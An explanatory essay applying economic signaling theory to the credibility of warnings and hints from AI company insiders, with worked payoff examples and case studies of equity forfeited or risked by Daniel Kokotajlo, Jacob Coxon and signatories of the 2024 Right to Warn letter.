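# Costly signals and cheap talk in statements by AI company insiders

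## How a cost can make a statement believable

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies run systems that the public has never used, and they decide privately how to test them and when to release them. Much of what outsiders hear about this comes from insiders, meaning current or former employees who have seen these systems or decisions. Some insiders warn, others boast or hint, and readers can rarely check what they say. Signaling theory, which economists developed from the 1970s onwards to explain hiring and other dealings between people who know different things, offers a partial solution. Readers who cannot test a claim can still ask what the speaker gave up to make it, and whether someone who did not mean it would have given up as much.

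In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned with a post on the social platform X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. A few weeks earlier, an employee of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, posted about Codex, the company's coding tool. Readers took the post as a clue to the release of a new model called Astra, and *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (Axios, 2026) reports that some turned to numerology to work out the date.

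Outsiders could check neither statement. Coxon's was about what his colleagues privately believe about an event that has not happened, and they presumably base those beliefs partly on systems that outsiders cannot examine. The Codex post evidently gave no date for Astra, since readers had to guess one, so a missed deadline could not prove it wrong. A similar episode in January 2025 shows how much a statement's exact wording affects whether outsiders can check it. Some readers had taken teasers from OpenAI staff as a sign that the company had secretly built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a human can. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company would not deploy AGI the next month and had not built it. Anyone could test the first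 claim by waiting, but readers had no way to check the second.

### Terms

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make, binds nobody and gives the listener no means of checking it. One example is Coxon's statement in his post that his warning was no "marketing stunt". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) notes that sceptics suspect AI companies of talking up the dangers of their products to make them seem all-powerful. Coxon may well have been telling the truth, but someone taking part in a marketing stunt would have written the same words, also at no cost.

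Leaving a company before receiving one's shares may be a costly signal. A costly signal is an act or statement whose cost would deter at least some of the people for whom it is untrue or insincere. The cost can be money, but it can also be time, lost friendships or sleepless nights. A cost that liars would accept as readily as honest people does not make a statement more believable.

A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it and accurate if it is true, and a good deal of confusion about insiders comes from treating the two as the same. An employee can warn of a disaster in good faith and be wrong, while someone who repeats a warning for attention, without believing it, can turn out to be right.

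A speaker's costs can be sunk or conditional. The speaker bears a sunk cost, such as giving up shares, whether the statement proves true or false, but bears a conditional cost, such as a lost bet or a perjury charge, only if it proves false.

### When speakers gain different amounts

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), the founding paper of the field, is about employers who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be. Asking is little use, because every applicant has reason to claim talent. Spence's idea was to look at what applicants choose to do when it costs them something. People act when the gain exceeds the cost, so an observer who roughly knows both can infer what kind of person would have found the act worthwhile.

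Two types of insider are enough to show how this reasoning works. The figures here are invented and measure whatever the speaker cares about. One insider believes that an unreleased system is dangerous and values the public's belief in the warning at 5, because that belief might lead to precautions. The other does not think the system is dangerous but would enjoy the attention, and values the public's belief at 2. If speaking out costs either of them 3, the believer gains 2 overall and speaks, while the non-believer would lose 1 and keeps quiet. A listener who hears the warning can then conclude that it came from a believer.

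| Price of speaking | Believer's net gain | Non-believer's net gain | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | both |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | the believer only |
| 6 | −1 | −4 | nobody |

In general, the price separates the two types when it lies between the two benefits:

benefit to the insincere < cost < benefit to the sincere

Economists call the result a separating equilibrium. Each type does what suits it best, and the listener interprets that choice correctly. The bottom row of the table shows that raising the cost makes warnings more credible only up to a point. When the cost exceeds 5, even insiders who believe the warning stay silent, so outsiders cannot tell from the absence of warnings whether a company's staff are worried.

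The believer gets the benefit of 5 only if the public believes the warning. If the chance of that is p, the expected benefit is 5p, so the believer will accept the cost of 3 only when p is above 0.6. An audience that has decided to dismiss all such warnings therefore gets fewer of them from sincere people, while the cost still deters insincere people.

The two-type example is also too simple. Real insiders who do not believe in a danger will differ in what they stand to gain from announcing one, and someone who expects a book contract worth 8 will willingly accept a cost of 3. This is why the definition of a costly signal requires only that the cost deter "at least some" of the insincere. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, explain that when everyone faces the same cost, the act shows that the actor expected a high benefit. The listener needs other grounds to infer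 that this benefit was averting a danger rather than gaining fame or settling a grudge.

### When a false statement costs more

The benefits can also be equal if the costs differ, which is the version Spence worked out. His example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. Getting y units of it costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones, who find it easier, only y/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so nobody has reason to get any amount other than zero or exactly y*.

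The less productive worker skips education if 1 > 2 − y*, or y* > 1. The more productive worker gets it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, or y* < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. At 1.5, for instance, the more productive worker nets 1.25 with education and 1 without it, while the less productive worker would net only 0.5 with it. Education raises the wage by 1 for both groups, so only the difference in its cost separates them. Spence said plainly that a signal fails without that difference, because if education cost everyone in his market the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

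For insiders, the equivalent is a statement that is cheap to make when true and expensive when false. Suppose that both speakers value the public's belief at 4, and that the statement costs 1 if it is true and 6 if it is false. Someone who knows it to be true gains 3 by speaking. Someone who knows it to be false would lose 2. The condition becomes:

cost of a true statement < benefit < cost of a false statement

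In Spence's model, employers learn how good a worker is some time after hiring, so each year they get evidence against any mistaken beliefs they hold about education. An equilibrium in the model is a set of beliefs that this feedback doesn't contradict. Readers of insider warnings lack this regular feedback. A reader who wrongly assumes that people who resign from AI companies are sincere, or that they are right, may not learn of the mistake for years, or ever on some questions.

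His model also deliberately leaves out reputation, because he was interested in people who enter the market too rarely to have a reputation for honesty to protect. That fits someone who resigns once and publishes a single letter, but it fits an employee who posts every week less well, since followers can compare the employee's old hints with later releases.

### What each kind of cost can reveal

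An insider who gives up shares takes the loss before anyone knows whether the feared system is lethal or harmless, so the loss is the same either way. It can therefore separate sincere insiders from insincere ones, but it has no direct bearing on whether the sincere ones are right. Wojtowicz and DeDeo reach the same limit more generally. They use "mental proof" for any observable act that certifies something about the actor's mind, and they point out that such proof can directly certify only *personal* facts, such as what someone values, intends or knows how to do. When many people separately prove that they hold a belief, an observer may infer that it is common among people like them, especially if coordination is unlikely, but this is still an inference about what people think.

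Listeners can learn more about a speaker's confidence from a conditional cost, which falls on the speaker only if the claim is false, than from a sunk cost, which falls either way. Suppose an insider would gain 2 from making a claim and would have to pay a penalty of 10 if it proved false. If the insider thinks the claim has probability q of being true, the expected penalty is 10 × (1 − q), which is less than the gain only when q is above 0.8. With a penalty of 40, the threshold rises to 0.95. Someone with a vague bad feeling and someone with a conclusive test result could both give up the same shares, but only the person with the test result would comfortably accept the penalty of 40. A conditional penalty also gives the speaker a reason to check the claim before making it, which a sunk cost does not.

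Even when a speaker stands to lose something by being wrong, the listener observes only the speaker's confidence, and confident people can be wrong. The two standard examples, perjury and bets, also differ in whom they penalize. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so the charge threatens liars and mostly spares people who are honestly mistaken, whereas a lost bet costs both the same.

An earlier version of this distinction comes from the study of war and diplomacy. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways a government can make a threat credible. It can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whether or not it carries out the threat. Or it can tie its hands by committing itself so publicly that its own citizens will punish it for backing down. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two mechanisms and tested all four in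 experiments, finding that each could improve credibility when the costs were high. But showing that people believe costly signals more does not by itself establish that they are right to. Fearon's hand-tying also concerns promises, where leaders are punished for failing to do something in their power. An insider's warning usually describes the world, so a conditional cost requires someone to determine, at some date, whether the description was accurate. A warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" is hard to bet on, because "could" may have been correct even if nothing happens, and nobody would be alive to collect if everyone died.

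People can also show that they know something without making a sacrifice. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a second kind of mental proof, borrowed from cryptography, in which a person does something that would be very improbable if they lacked the knowledge they claim to have. For example, an employee who published an unreleased model's exact score on a test weeks before the company confirmed it would prove that they had access to inside information, without necessarily giving anything up. This would not show whether their judgment of the model was good.

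The main worry is that AI is making some signals easier to produce. A long, closely argued resignation letter used to show that its writer had spent days thinking, but a language model can now produce one in a minute. If everyone can write such a letter without effort, its length no longer distinguishes anyone. Forfeiting shares still costs an insider as much money as it did before, at least so far.

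### Why people believe some free talk

Most of what people tell each other costs nothing to say, but most of it is still worth listening to. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why using the example of a job applicant, Sally, and a company, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco does not and initially considers the two equally likely. Rayco has a demanding job, which suits high ability, and an undemanding one, which suits low ability. Each cell below lists Sally's payoff first and Rayco's second.

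| Sally's ability | Interests agree: demanding job | Interests agree: undemanding job | Interests conflict: demanding job | Interests conflict: undemanding job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

When their interests agree, Sally can tell Rayco what her ability is, and Rayco will believe her without a diploma or any sacrifice. If her ability is low, the demanding job would make her miserable, so a lie would hurt her as well as the company. She therefore wants Rayco to think her ability is high if and only if it is.

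The conflicting version changes only one number. A low-ability Sally now gets 2 from the demanding job instead of 0, perhaps because it pays better and Rayco has trouble monitoring her work. Sally would therefore say "my ability is high" whether or not it was true, so Rayco has to ignore it. Rayco still thinks high and low ability are equally likely, so it expects 0.5 from offering the demanding job and 1.5 from offering the undemanding one, and it always offers the undemanding one. A high-ability Sally gets 0, although she and Rayco would both have been better off if Rayco could have believed her.

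A cost of applying for the demanding job could make Sally's claim about her ability believable. Getting that job rather than the other is worth 2 to an able Sally but only 1 to a less able one. If applying cost either of them 1.5, only the able Sally would apply. The earlier example of the believer and the non-believer works the same way, with larger numbers.

When an AI company engineer tells a counterpart elsewhere that a shared testing tool has a security hole, their interests largely agree, at least if both want it fixed. An employee who owns shares and hints that the next model is astonishing has interests further from the audience's, because the employee benefits from the excitement whether or not the model deserves it. Many cases fall between these two. Interests partly agree in them, and cheap talk can convey rough information, which matters for interpreting vague posts.

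Farrell and Rabin also point out that ignoring cheap talk is always consistent with rationality. If listeners pay no attention, speakers have no reason to say anything meaningful, and if what they say is meaningless, listeners are right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to describe people who share a language and have no reason to lie this way. They argue that real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then consider why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also concede that people lie less than the theory predicts. In bargaining experiments by Valley and colleagues, people who could talk freely did better than the theoretical maximum for ruthless bargainers with private information. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. *Cheap Talk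 Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of communication between AI agents, lists reputation and a reliable record of past behaviour among the other things that can support cheap talk. An insider's cheap talk may therefore be honest, but a stranger can't tell from the statement alone which insiders are honest.

### From a statement to a probability

How much any of this should change a listener's mind depends on the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. A statement that insiders would make equally often in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing, however dramatic it sounds. The rule for using the ratio is the odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence:

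odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some unreleased system is dangerous, and has one particular insider in mind. If the system is dangerous, there is a 60% chance that this insider believes so. If it is not, there is still a 20% chance, because people misread evidence. Suppose also that a sunk cost ensures that the insider speaks if he or she believes the system is dangerous and stays silent otherwise. If the insider speaks, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, which raises the odds of danger from 1:4 to 3:4. That is a probability of about 43%, so the listener can be certain that the speaker is sincere and still think the claim more likely false than true.

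If the same warning were free, and an insider who didn't believe it had a 50% chance of issuing it anyway, the listener would hear it 80% of the time when the system is dangerous (60% from belief, plus half of the remaining 40%) and 60% of the time when it is not. The ratio would fall to 1.33, and the listener's probability of danger would reach only 25%. A conditional cost can reduce the insider's own errors, which a sunk cost does not affect. If the threat of a penalty made the insider check the evidence again, so that the chance of a warning fell from 60% to 50% when the danger is real and from 20% to 5% when it is not, the ratio would be 10 and the listener's probability of danger would rise to about 71%.

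## Counting the money an insider gave up

The cost of speaking was known in the examples so far, but readers have to estimate it for a real insider, and the figure in the headlines is often wrong. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so the amount at stake depends on contract terms that outsiders seldom see and on a share price that can move by a quarter within a week.

A workable estimate starts with whether the person already owned the shares. It then needs the shares' value and the chance of losing them, both as they appeared on the day of the decision. The reader can compare that loss with the person's wealth and potential earnings elsewhere. The last step is to list the shares the person still holds. Public information covers most of these steps for Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, but only the early ones for Coxon.

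### Did the shares belong to the insider?

Shares granted to a new employee become the employee's own over time, usually in instalments, through a process called vesting. The first date on which any shares vest is called the cliff. Employees who leave keep only the shares that have vested, so someone who leaves even a day before the cliff gets nothing. Some grants consist of options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price and are worth only the amount by which the market price exceeds it. Others consist of restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later at no charge.

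Employees normally keep their vested equity when they resign. Mills points out that other researchers who quit over safety, particularly those from Google, had worked for years and presumably left after their shares had vested. Resigning may have cost them much future income, but probably little that they had already earned.

Unvested shares go back to the company when an insider leaves. Only part of their value counts as a sacrifice, because they are largely payment for work that the person will no longer do. A researcher who gives up three years of unvested shares can spend those years earning money at another employer. A grant that a manager has only promised counts for even less, because the company might never have made it.

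One formula covers all of these cases:

expected loss = value of the shares × (chance of getting them otherwise − chance of getting them after acting)

"Acting" means whatever the insider did, such as resigning, refusing a contract or speaking to the press. If the shares have vested and the company cannot take them back, the chance of keeping them is 100% either way, and the insider loses none of them by resigning, however large the holding. "Otherwise" means what would have happened if the insider had not acted, which may include being fired. An employee who was about to be fired had little chance of reaching the next vesting date anyway, so that person gave up little money by resigning in protest.

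### What were they worth on the day?

To estimate what an insider gave up, the reader needs the share price and the odds as they looked at the time, because hindsight distorts the estimate. An insider who gave up shares in a company that later collapsed still gave up something, and an insider whose employer threatened to cancel shares and then relented still took a risk.

Someone deciding in early September, for example, could not have known the share prices from Anthropic's stock market listing. Two weeks before Coxon resigned, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that the company was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion. It listed on 19 November at $83 a share, which *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) equated to $1.5 trillion. The first public trade was at $111.50, and by 24 November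 the shares had closed at $81.91, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The rules for selling were also unsettled. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* described a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the listing itself, and talk of making them wait longer than usual afterwards.

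The listing also produced a much-quoted average of $43.9 million in equity per employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gives the calculation. Staff held options on about 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units for another 1.03 billion. At $83 each, that makes $232.5 billion, divided among roughly 5,300 employees.

This figure is a poor guide to what any one person would lose by leaving. Totals of this kind normally include awards that have yet to vest. This one also counts each option at the full share price, although the holder must pay to use it. That makes little difference for Anthropic's staff as a whole, because the average price of using an option was only $2.91 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). But a late joiner whose options cost $60 each to use would gain $23 a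 share at the listing price, rather than $83.

The holdings behind the average were also very uneven. Cameron cites Hill.com estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, up to 2,800 held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million. If 2,800 of 5,300 employees held more than $10 million, the median employee had only a little more than that, or about a quarter of the average. Someone who joined a few months before the listing presumably had much less.

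Staff also could not turn all of this into cash immediately. Most insiders at a newly listed company are under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. Fore reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company's results for 2026. An employee with $10 million of shares at the listing price could sell $1 million on the first day and $3.5 million after the results, but would have to wait longer to sell the remaining $5.5 million. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) adds that more shares can be sold after each earnings report over the next year, and that former employees could also sell on the first day, so a person who had left with vested shares could sell some of them then.

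The value of the shares can change in the meantime. That $10 million holding was worth $13.4 million at the first trade and $9.9 million at the close on 24 November. Employees of Cerebras, an AI chip maker that listed about six months earlier, fared worse. Its shares fell sharply, and The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* calls this bad news for staff who kept theirs. Paper values should be discounted somewhat for this risk, though it is hard to say by how much.

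Forfeited shares are harder to value when the insider is warning about AI, because someone who really believes that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade has less use for shares that vest in 2029. The sincere person therefore gives up less, in his or her own eyes, than an insincere colleague would by forfeiting the same grant. This helps the listener, because Spence's model relies on this kind of difference in cost. The relevant value is what the shares would have been worth to someone who did not believe the warning, and the market price is a reasonable guide to that.

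The amount given up is only a guide, because people can also think their shares are worth little for reasons unrelated to safety. Cameron reports that before the listing, David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, called Anthropic's business model "terribly unprofitable". An employee who privately agreed with him would have felt they were losing little by giving up their shares.

### Heavy and light prices for the same grant

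A $1 million loss would ruin some AI company employees and barely inconvenience others. The table shows a $2 million grant in several situations, using illustrative figures. The last column is the expected loss divided by the sum of the person's other wealth and the value of the shares at stake.

| Situation | Other wealth | Shares at stake | Chance that acting loses them | Expected loss | Share of wealth |
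|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vested, and the company cannot cancel them | $350,000 | none | 0% | $0 | 0% |
| Vested, but the company may cancel them | $350,000 | $2 million | 50% | $1 million | 43% |
| The same, with a richer employee | $20 million | $2 million | 50% | $1 million | 5% |
| Vested, and the company is unlikely to cancel them | $350,000 | $2 million | 5% | $100,000 | 4% |
| An eighth vests in two months, and the employee resigns now | $350,000 | $250,000 | 95% | $237,500 | 40% |
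| The same, with a richer employee | $20 million | $250,000 | 95% | $237,500 | 1% |

A newspaper could truthfully say that all six people had a $2 million grant when they took a stand. In the two rows about resigning, 95% is the chance that the employee would otherwise have lasted until the vesting date. Those rows leave out the other seven-eighths of the grant, on the assumption that the next job pays as well as the old one. If it pays less, the loss is larger.

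How much someone gives up by resigning thus depends largely on what they earn elsewhere. In August 2026, according to Fore, Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, so $2 million is about five to six years of base pay at that level. Someone who joins a rival that compensates them for the lost grant has given up almost nothing, while someone who moves to a charity on a third of the salary has given up a lot, even if no shares were involved.

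The estimate should also include any shares the speaker keeps. They add to the wealth that makes a loss easier to bear, and their price may respond to what the speaker says. An insider who forfeits shares in one AI company but holds shares in another still has a financial stake in the industry.

### Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting, and announced his resignation on the web forum LessWrong in April 2024. At the time, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a contract that included a non-disparagement agreement. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Kelsey Piper, who reported on the contract for Vox, wrote that it barred former employees for life from criticising OpenAI, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then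 broke the agreement, could lose all their vested shares.

People normally keep their vested shares when they leave a company, so this contract attached a financial cost to criticism that resigning alone would not have had. Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, reports that he disclosed this in a LessWrong comment on 11 May and put the shares at about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated their value at $1.7 to $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had a total of about $2 to $2.4 million and would have had $300,000 to $350,000 left without the shares.

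Outsiders can't know how likely Kokotajlo thought he was to lose the equity, and the evidence is mixed. The threat was explicit, and AIWI's summary of his comment describes the equity as forfeited, which suggests that he may have considered it gone. But AIWI also notes that the terms may not have been legally valid. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quotes, everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. If so, he had no earlier refusal to help him judge whether OpenAI would carry out the threat.

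It turns out not to matter very much, because he was risking so large a part of what he had. Economists often assume that losing a given fraction of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, a probability p of losing 85% of everything is as bad as losing this fraction for certain:

equivalent certain loss = 1 − 0.15^p

If p is 50%, the risk is as bad as a certain loss of 61% of the family's wealth. If p is only 10%, it is still as bad as a certain loss of 17%, or roughly $350,000 to $400,000. So even if Kokotajlo was fairly confident that OpenAI would back down, he accepted a risk equivalent to a substantial financial loss.

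The calculation exaggerates in one respect, because net worth excludes future earnings. If the family could expect to save another $3 million over their careers, shares worth $2 million would be about 37% of their lifetime resources. His next job doesn't otherwise reduce the cost, because he had already resigned and could presumably have taken it whether he signed or not.

Kokotajlo seems to have lost nothing. Vox published Piper's investigation on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Altman posted that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity, and OpenAI then told former staff in a memo that it never had. Altman also apologised and said he had not known about the provisions for taking shares back, although Vox reported that senior leaders including Altman had signed off on them. If Vox was right, Kokotajlo's risk was probably greater than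 if the company's leaders had not noticed the provisions.

His refusal is still just as informative after OpenAI's retreat, because he made it at least a week earlier and could not have counted on the publicity that followed. OpenAI promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreements and to release former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual. A similar refusal by someone else would now be much weaker evidence, because a person who declines to sign after a public assurance that vested shares are safe risks very little.

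The agreement also makes it hard to interpret the silence of people who signed it. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. A former employee who signed in 2022 and never criticised OpenAI may have had no complaints, or may have been protecting a few million dollars. Outsiders couldn't tell which, and most of them didn't know about the agreement until May 2024.

Giving up the money left Kokotajlo free to criticise the company later. He wrote at the time that he was "not sure what I'd want to say yet" and was a bit scared of media attention. On 4 June, when he and other insiders published an open letter about the right to warn, he said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, a statement that put no further shares at risk.

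The refusal still supports that statement indirectly. Someone who thought well of OpenAI would be unlikely to risk most of their family's savings to stay free to criticize it, and Kokotajlo had already said in April that he thought safety was losing out to speed. But the refusal supports all of his later criticisms about equally, so it can't help a reader decide which are best founded. Some people would also refuse a lifelong ban on criticism on principle, even if they had no particular criticism in mind.

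The April posts did not mention the refusal, which counts in his favour. A sacrifice can't win the trust of people who don't know about it, so he probably did not make it for show. However, he disclosed it within weeks, and the 85% figure went viral.

### Coxon and the six-month cliff

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after four months at Anthropic. He told Axios that employees have to stay for six months before any shares vest. Outsiders have only his word for this, but it is reasonable to believe him because Anthropic could easily have contradicted a false account and made him look foolish.

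Coxon has not disclosed the size of his grant, and the figures from the listing are of little use in estimating it. If nearly every employee was a millionaire at $83 a share, a recent hire's whole grant was probably worth more than $1 million. But the millionaire estimate comes from a model and covers people who still worked there. Coxon would have received only part of his grant at the cliff. If that part was an eighth of $1 million, he gave up $125,000 by not waiting, about four months of base pay at the salaries Anthropic was advertising. Public information does not rule out a figure ten times as large.

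The timing of Coxon's resignation is more informative than the amount he gave up. He could have stayed until early November, collected the first instalment, resigned and published the same post, still before the company listed. If he had left in September and said nothing, he would have lost the same shares. His departure date therefore determined what he forfeited, regardless of what he said. Anthropic had stopped including non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements in 2024, so the post itself presumably put no shares at risk.

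His loss is therefore good evidence that he did not want to spend another two months at Anthropic. That fits his explanation that AI models are becoming harder to monitor while companies are under pressure to win. He could also have left because he disliked the job, expected to lose it or had a better offer, and no public evidence settles whether any of these applied to him. Kokotajlo's refusal is easier to interpret because the contract he rejected was specifically about criticism.

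Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Huamani reports that Coxon spent three years at the two companies, which leaves up to two years and eight months at OpenAI. He could have built up a large holding in that time, and investors had last valued the company at $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). It is not public how many shares he has or whether he can sell them.

Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That seems right about Anthropic, but it leaves out the OpenAI shares. In his post, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. A former OpenAI employee could have lost every vested share for writing that under the contract that Kokotajlo refused. But OpenAI had withdrawn those terms two years earlier, so Coxon probably did not run that risk.

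How much the lost grant hurt Coxon depends mostly on the value of his OpenAI holding. If it is worth $20 million, he is close to the bottom row of the table, where an instalment of $250,000 is about 1% of the employee's wealth. If it is small and he has few other savings, the same instalment could be 40% of his wealth. He could narrow this down by publishing the size of the grant he gave up and the value of the shares he kept.

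## Counting career damage and legal exposure

A lost job, a manager's distrust or a lawsuit has no market price, so these costs are harder to estimate than forfeited shares. The method is much the same, though. The reader asks how likely the insider was to suffer the loss and what he or she could have fallen back on. For a career, that gives roughly:

expected career loss = chance of losing the job × (pay lost while looking + lower pay afterwards)

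Suppose two employees each earn $360,000 a year, near the middle of the range Anthropic was advertising in August 2026, and signing a critical letter gives each a 30% chance of losing the job. The first would find equally well-paid work after two months. She stands to lose $60,000, so her expected loss is $18,000. The second would need eight months to find work and would then earn half as much for five years. He stands to lose $1.14 million, so his expected loss is $342,000, or 19 times hers.

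### The Right to Warn signatories

The best evidence on actual careers comes from the signatories of an open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The 13 signatories were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. Seven signed by name, and AIWI has traced what they did next.

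| Signatory | Position when the letter appeared | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Had left OpenAI | Heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Jacob Hilton | Had left OpenAI | Heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation |
| William Saunders | Had left OpenAI in February 2024 | Works at Anthropic |
| Daniel Ziegler | Had left OpenAI in 2021 | Works at Anthropic |
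| Carroll Wainwright | Left OpenAI in June 2024 | Has worked for an undisclosed organisation since August 2024 |
| Ramana Kumar | Had left Google DeepMind | Employer unknown; leads an open-source software project |
| Neel Nanda | Worked at Google DeepMind | Still there, leading a research team |

Three of the seven work at leading AI companies and two run organisations in the field. Wainwright was apparently between jobs for about two months. Saunders did much more than sign a letter. He told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe, and he now works at one of those companies.

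Two well-known departures from OpenAI that spring fit the same pattern. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team's work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He complained publicly that safety had lost out to products and joined Anthropic the same month. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the same team, in April for leaking, and he published a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence on the day of the open letter. He then founded an investment fund that bets on AI.

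Readers should be sceptical of claims that one of these people threw away a career. By speaking out, they may have lost friendships or missed out on a better job that they never heard about. But a skilled AI researcher who criticised OpenAI in 2024 could find good work elsewhere, and most of them could presumably have guessed this at the time.

Other employees have less reason for confidence. People who expect to find good work afterwards are more likely to sign by name, so the seven probably had better prospects than the colleagues who kept quiet. They were also mostly technical researchers, whom several companies and charities wanted to hire. An employee in communications or sales might struggle more, because the next employer would be hiring partly for discretion. A foreign engineer who leaves a job on an employer-sponsored US visa usually has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor. A spouse's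 career may also be at risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal think tank's analysis of a Californian law, points out that in the San Francisco Bay Area both spouses often work in AI, and that the law does not protect a whistleblower's family.

The letter is also only a partial test of the career damage insiders risk by speaking out. Six of the seven named signatories had left or were leaving the company they criticised, so it could not fire them. Nanda seems to have been the only one with a job at either company to lose, and he kept it.

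A more recent case shows that even when an insider loses a job, it can be hard to establish whether speaking out was the reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her objections led to the loss of her job and part of her reputation if her account is right, but may have done her no harm if the company's is. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and colleagues who are thinking of objecting have to guess too.

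### What current staff say they would lose

Safety researchers at AI companies who have publicly discussed the risks of speaking out tend to worry less about being fired than about losing influence. Most companies would rather not create a martyr by firing someone for stating an opinion, but senior managers might start to see the safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. An employee who says something inflammatory on a podcast may also lose permission to give interviews. By these accounts, dismissal becomes a risk when the employee keeps giving interviews after the company has said no.

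Views differ on how large these costs are. Some researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly supported a halt to the development of superintelligence while working there, and one at Anthropic reports saying such things internally with few social consequences. A former OpenAI employee remembers a vague fear of speaking publicly that, in hindsight, seems to have had little concrete basis. He was afraid of being fired even when he hardly cared whether he stayed.

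As with shares, the relevant loss is the one the speaker expected, so an imaginary threat can keep an insincere person quiet as effectively as a real threat can. But the threat must be of something that the insincere person minds losing, and influence often isn't. An employee who believes that a system is dangerous wants influence in order to make it safer, while one who only wants attention may have little use for it.

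In the first example, the believer valued the public's belief at 5 and the non-believer valued it at 2. Suppose speaking out reduced the believer's influence by an amount worth 6, but the non-believer's by an amount worth only 1. The believer would lose 1 overall by speaking and the non-believer would gain 1, so only the insincere person would speak. Real cases rarely turn out this way, since ambitious people who don't care about safety want influence too. Still, a reader should give an employee less credit for risking influence than for risking money, and shouldn't conclude from the silence of a company's safety team that its members are unworried. Many of them may think they can do more good by keeping their influence inside the company.

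Critics reply that keeping quiet to preserve influence suits the companies. If every worried employee does it, governments never learn how many are worried, and the influence may be worth little. The critics may be right about what employees should do, but an employee who thinks silence preserves useful influence will still keep quiet.

### What anonymity does to the cost

Six of the 13 signatories of the Right to Warn letter withheld their names. AIWI reports that four of them were working at OpenAI at the time and two had left. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, which suggests that staff expected signing by name to harm them, even though the company had promised a few weeks earlier to drop its threats to take away shares. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because withholding a name is easy and people may do it to avoid even a small risk.

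An anonymous signatory still runs some risk of discovery:

cost of an anonymous statement = chance of discovery × cost of a signed one

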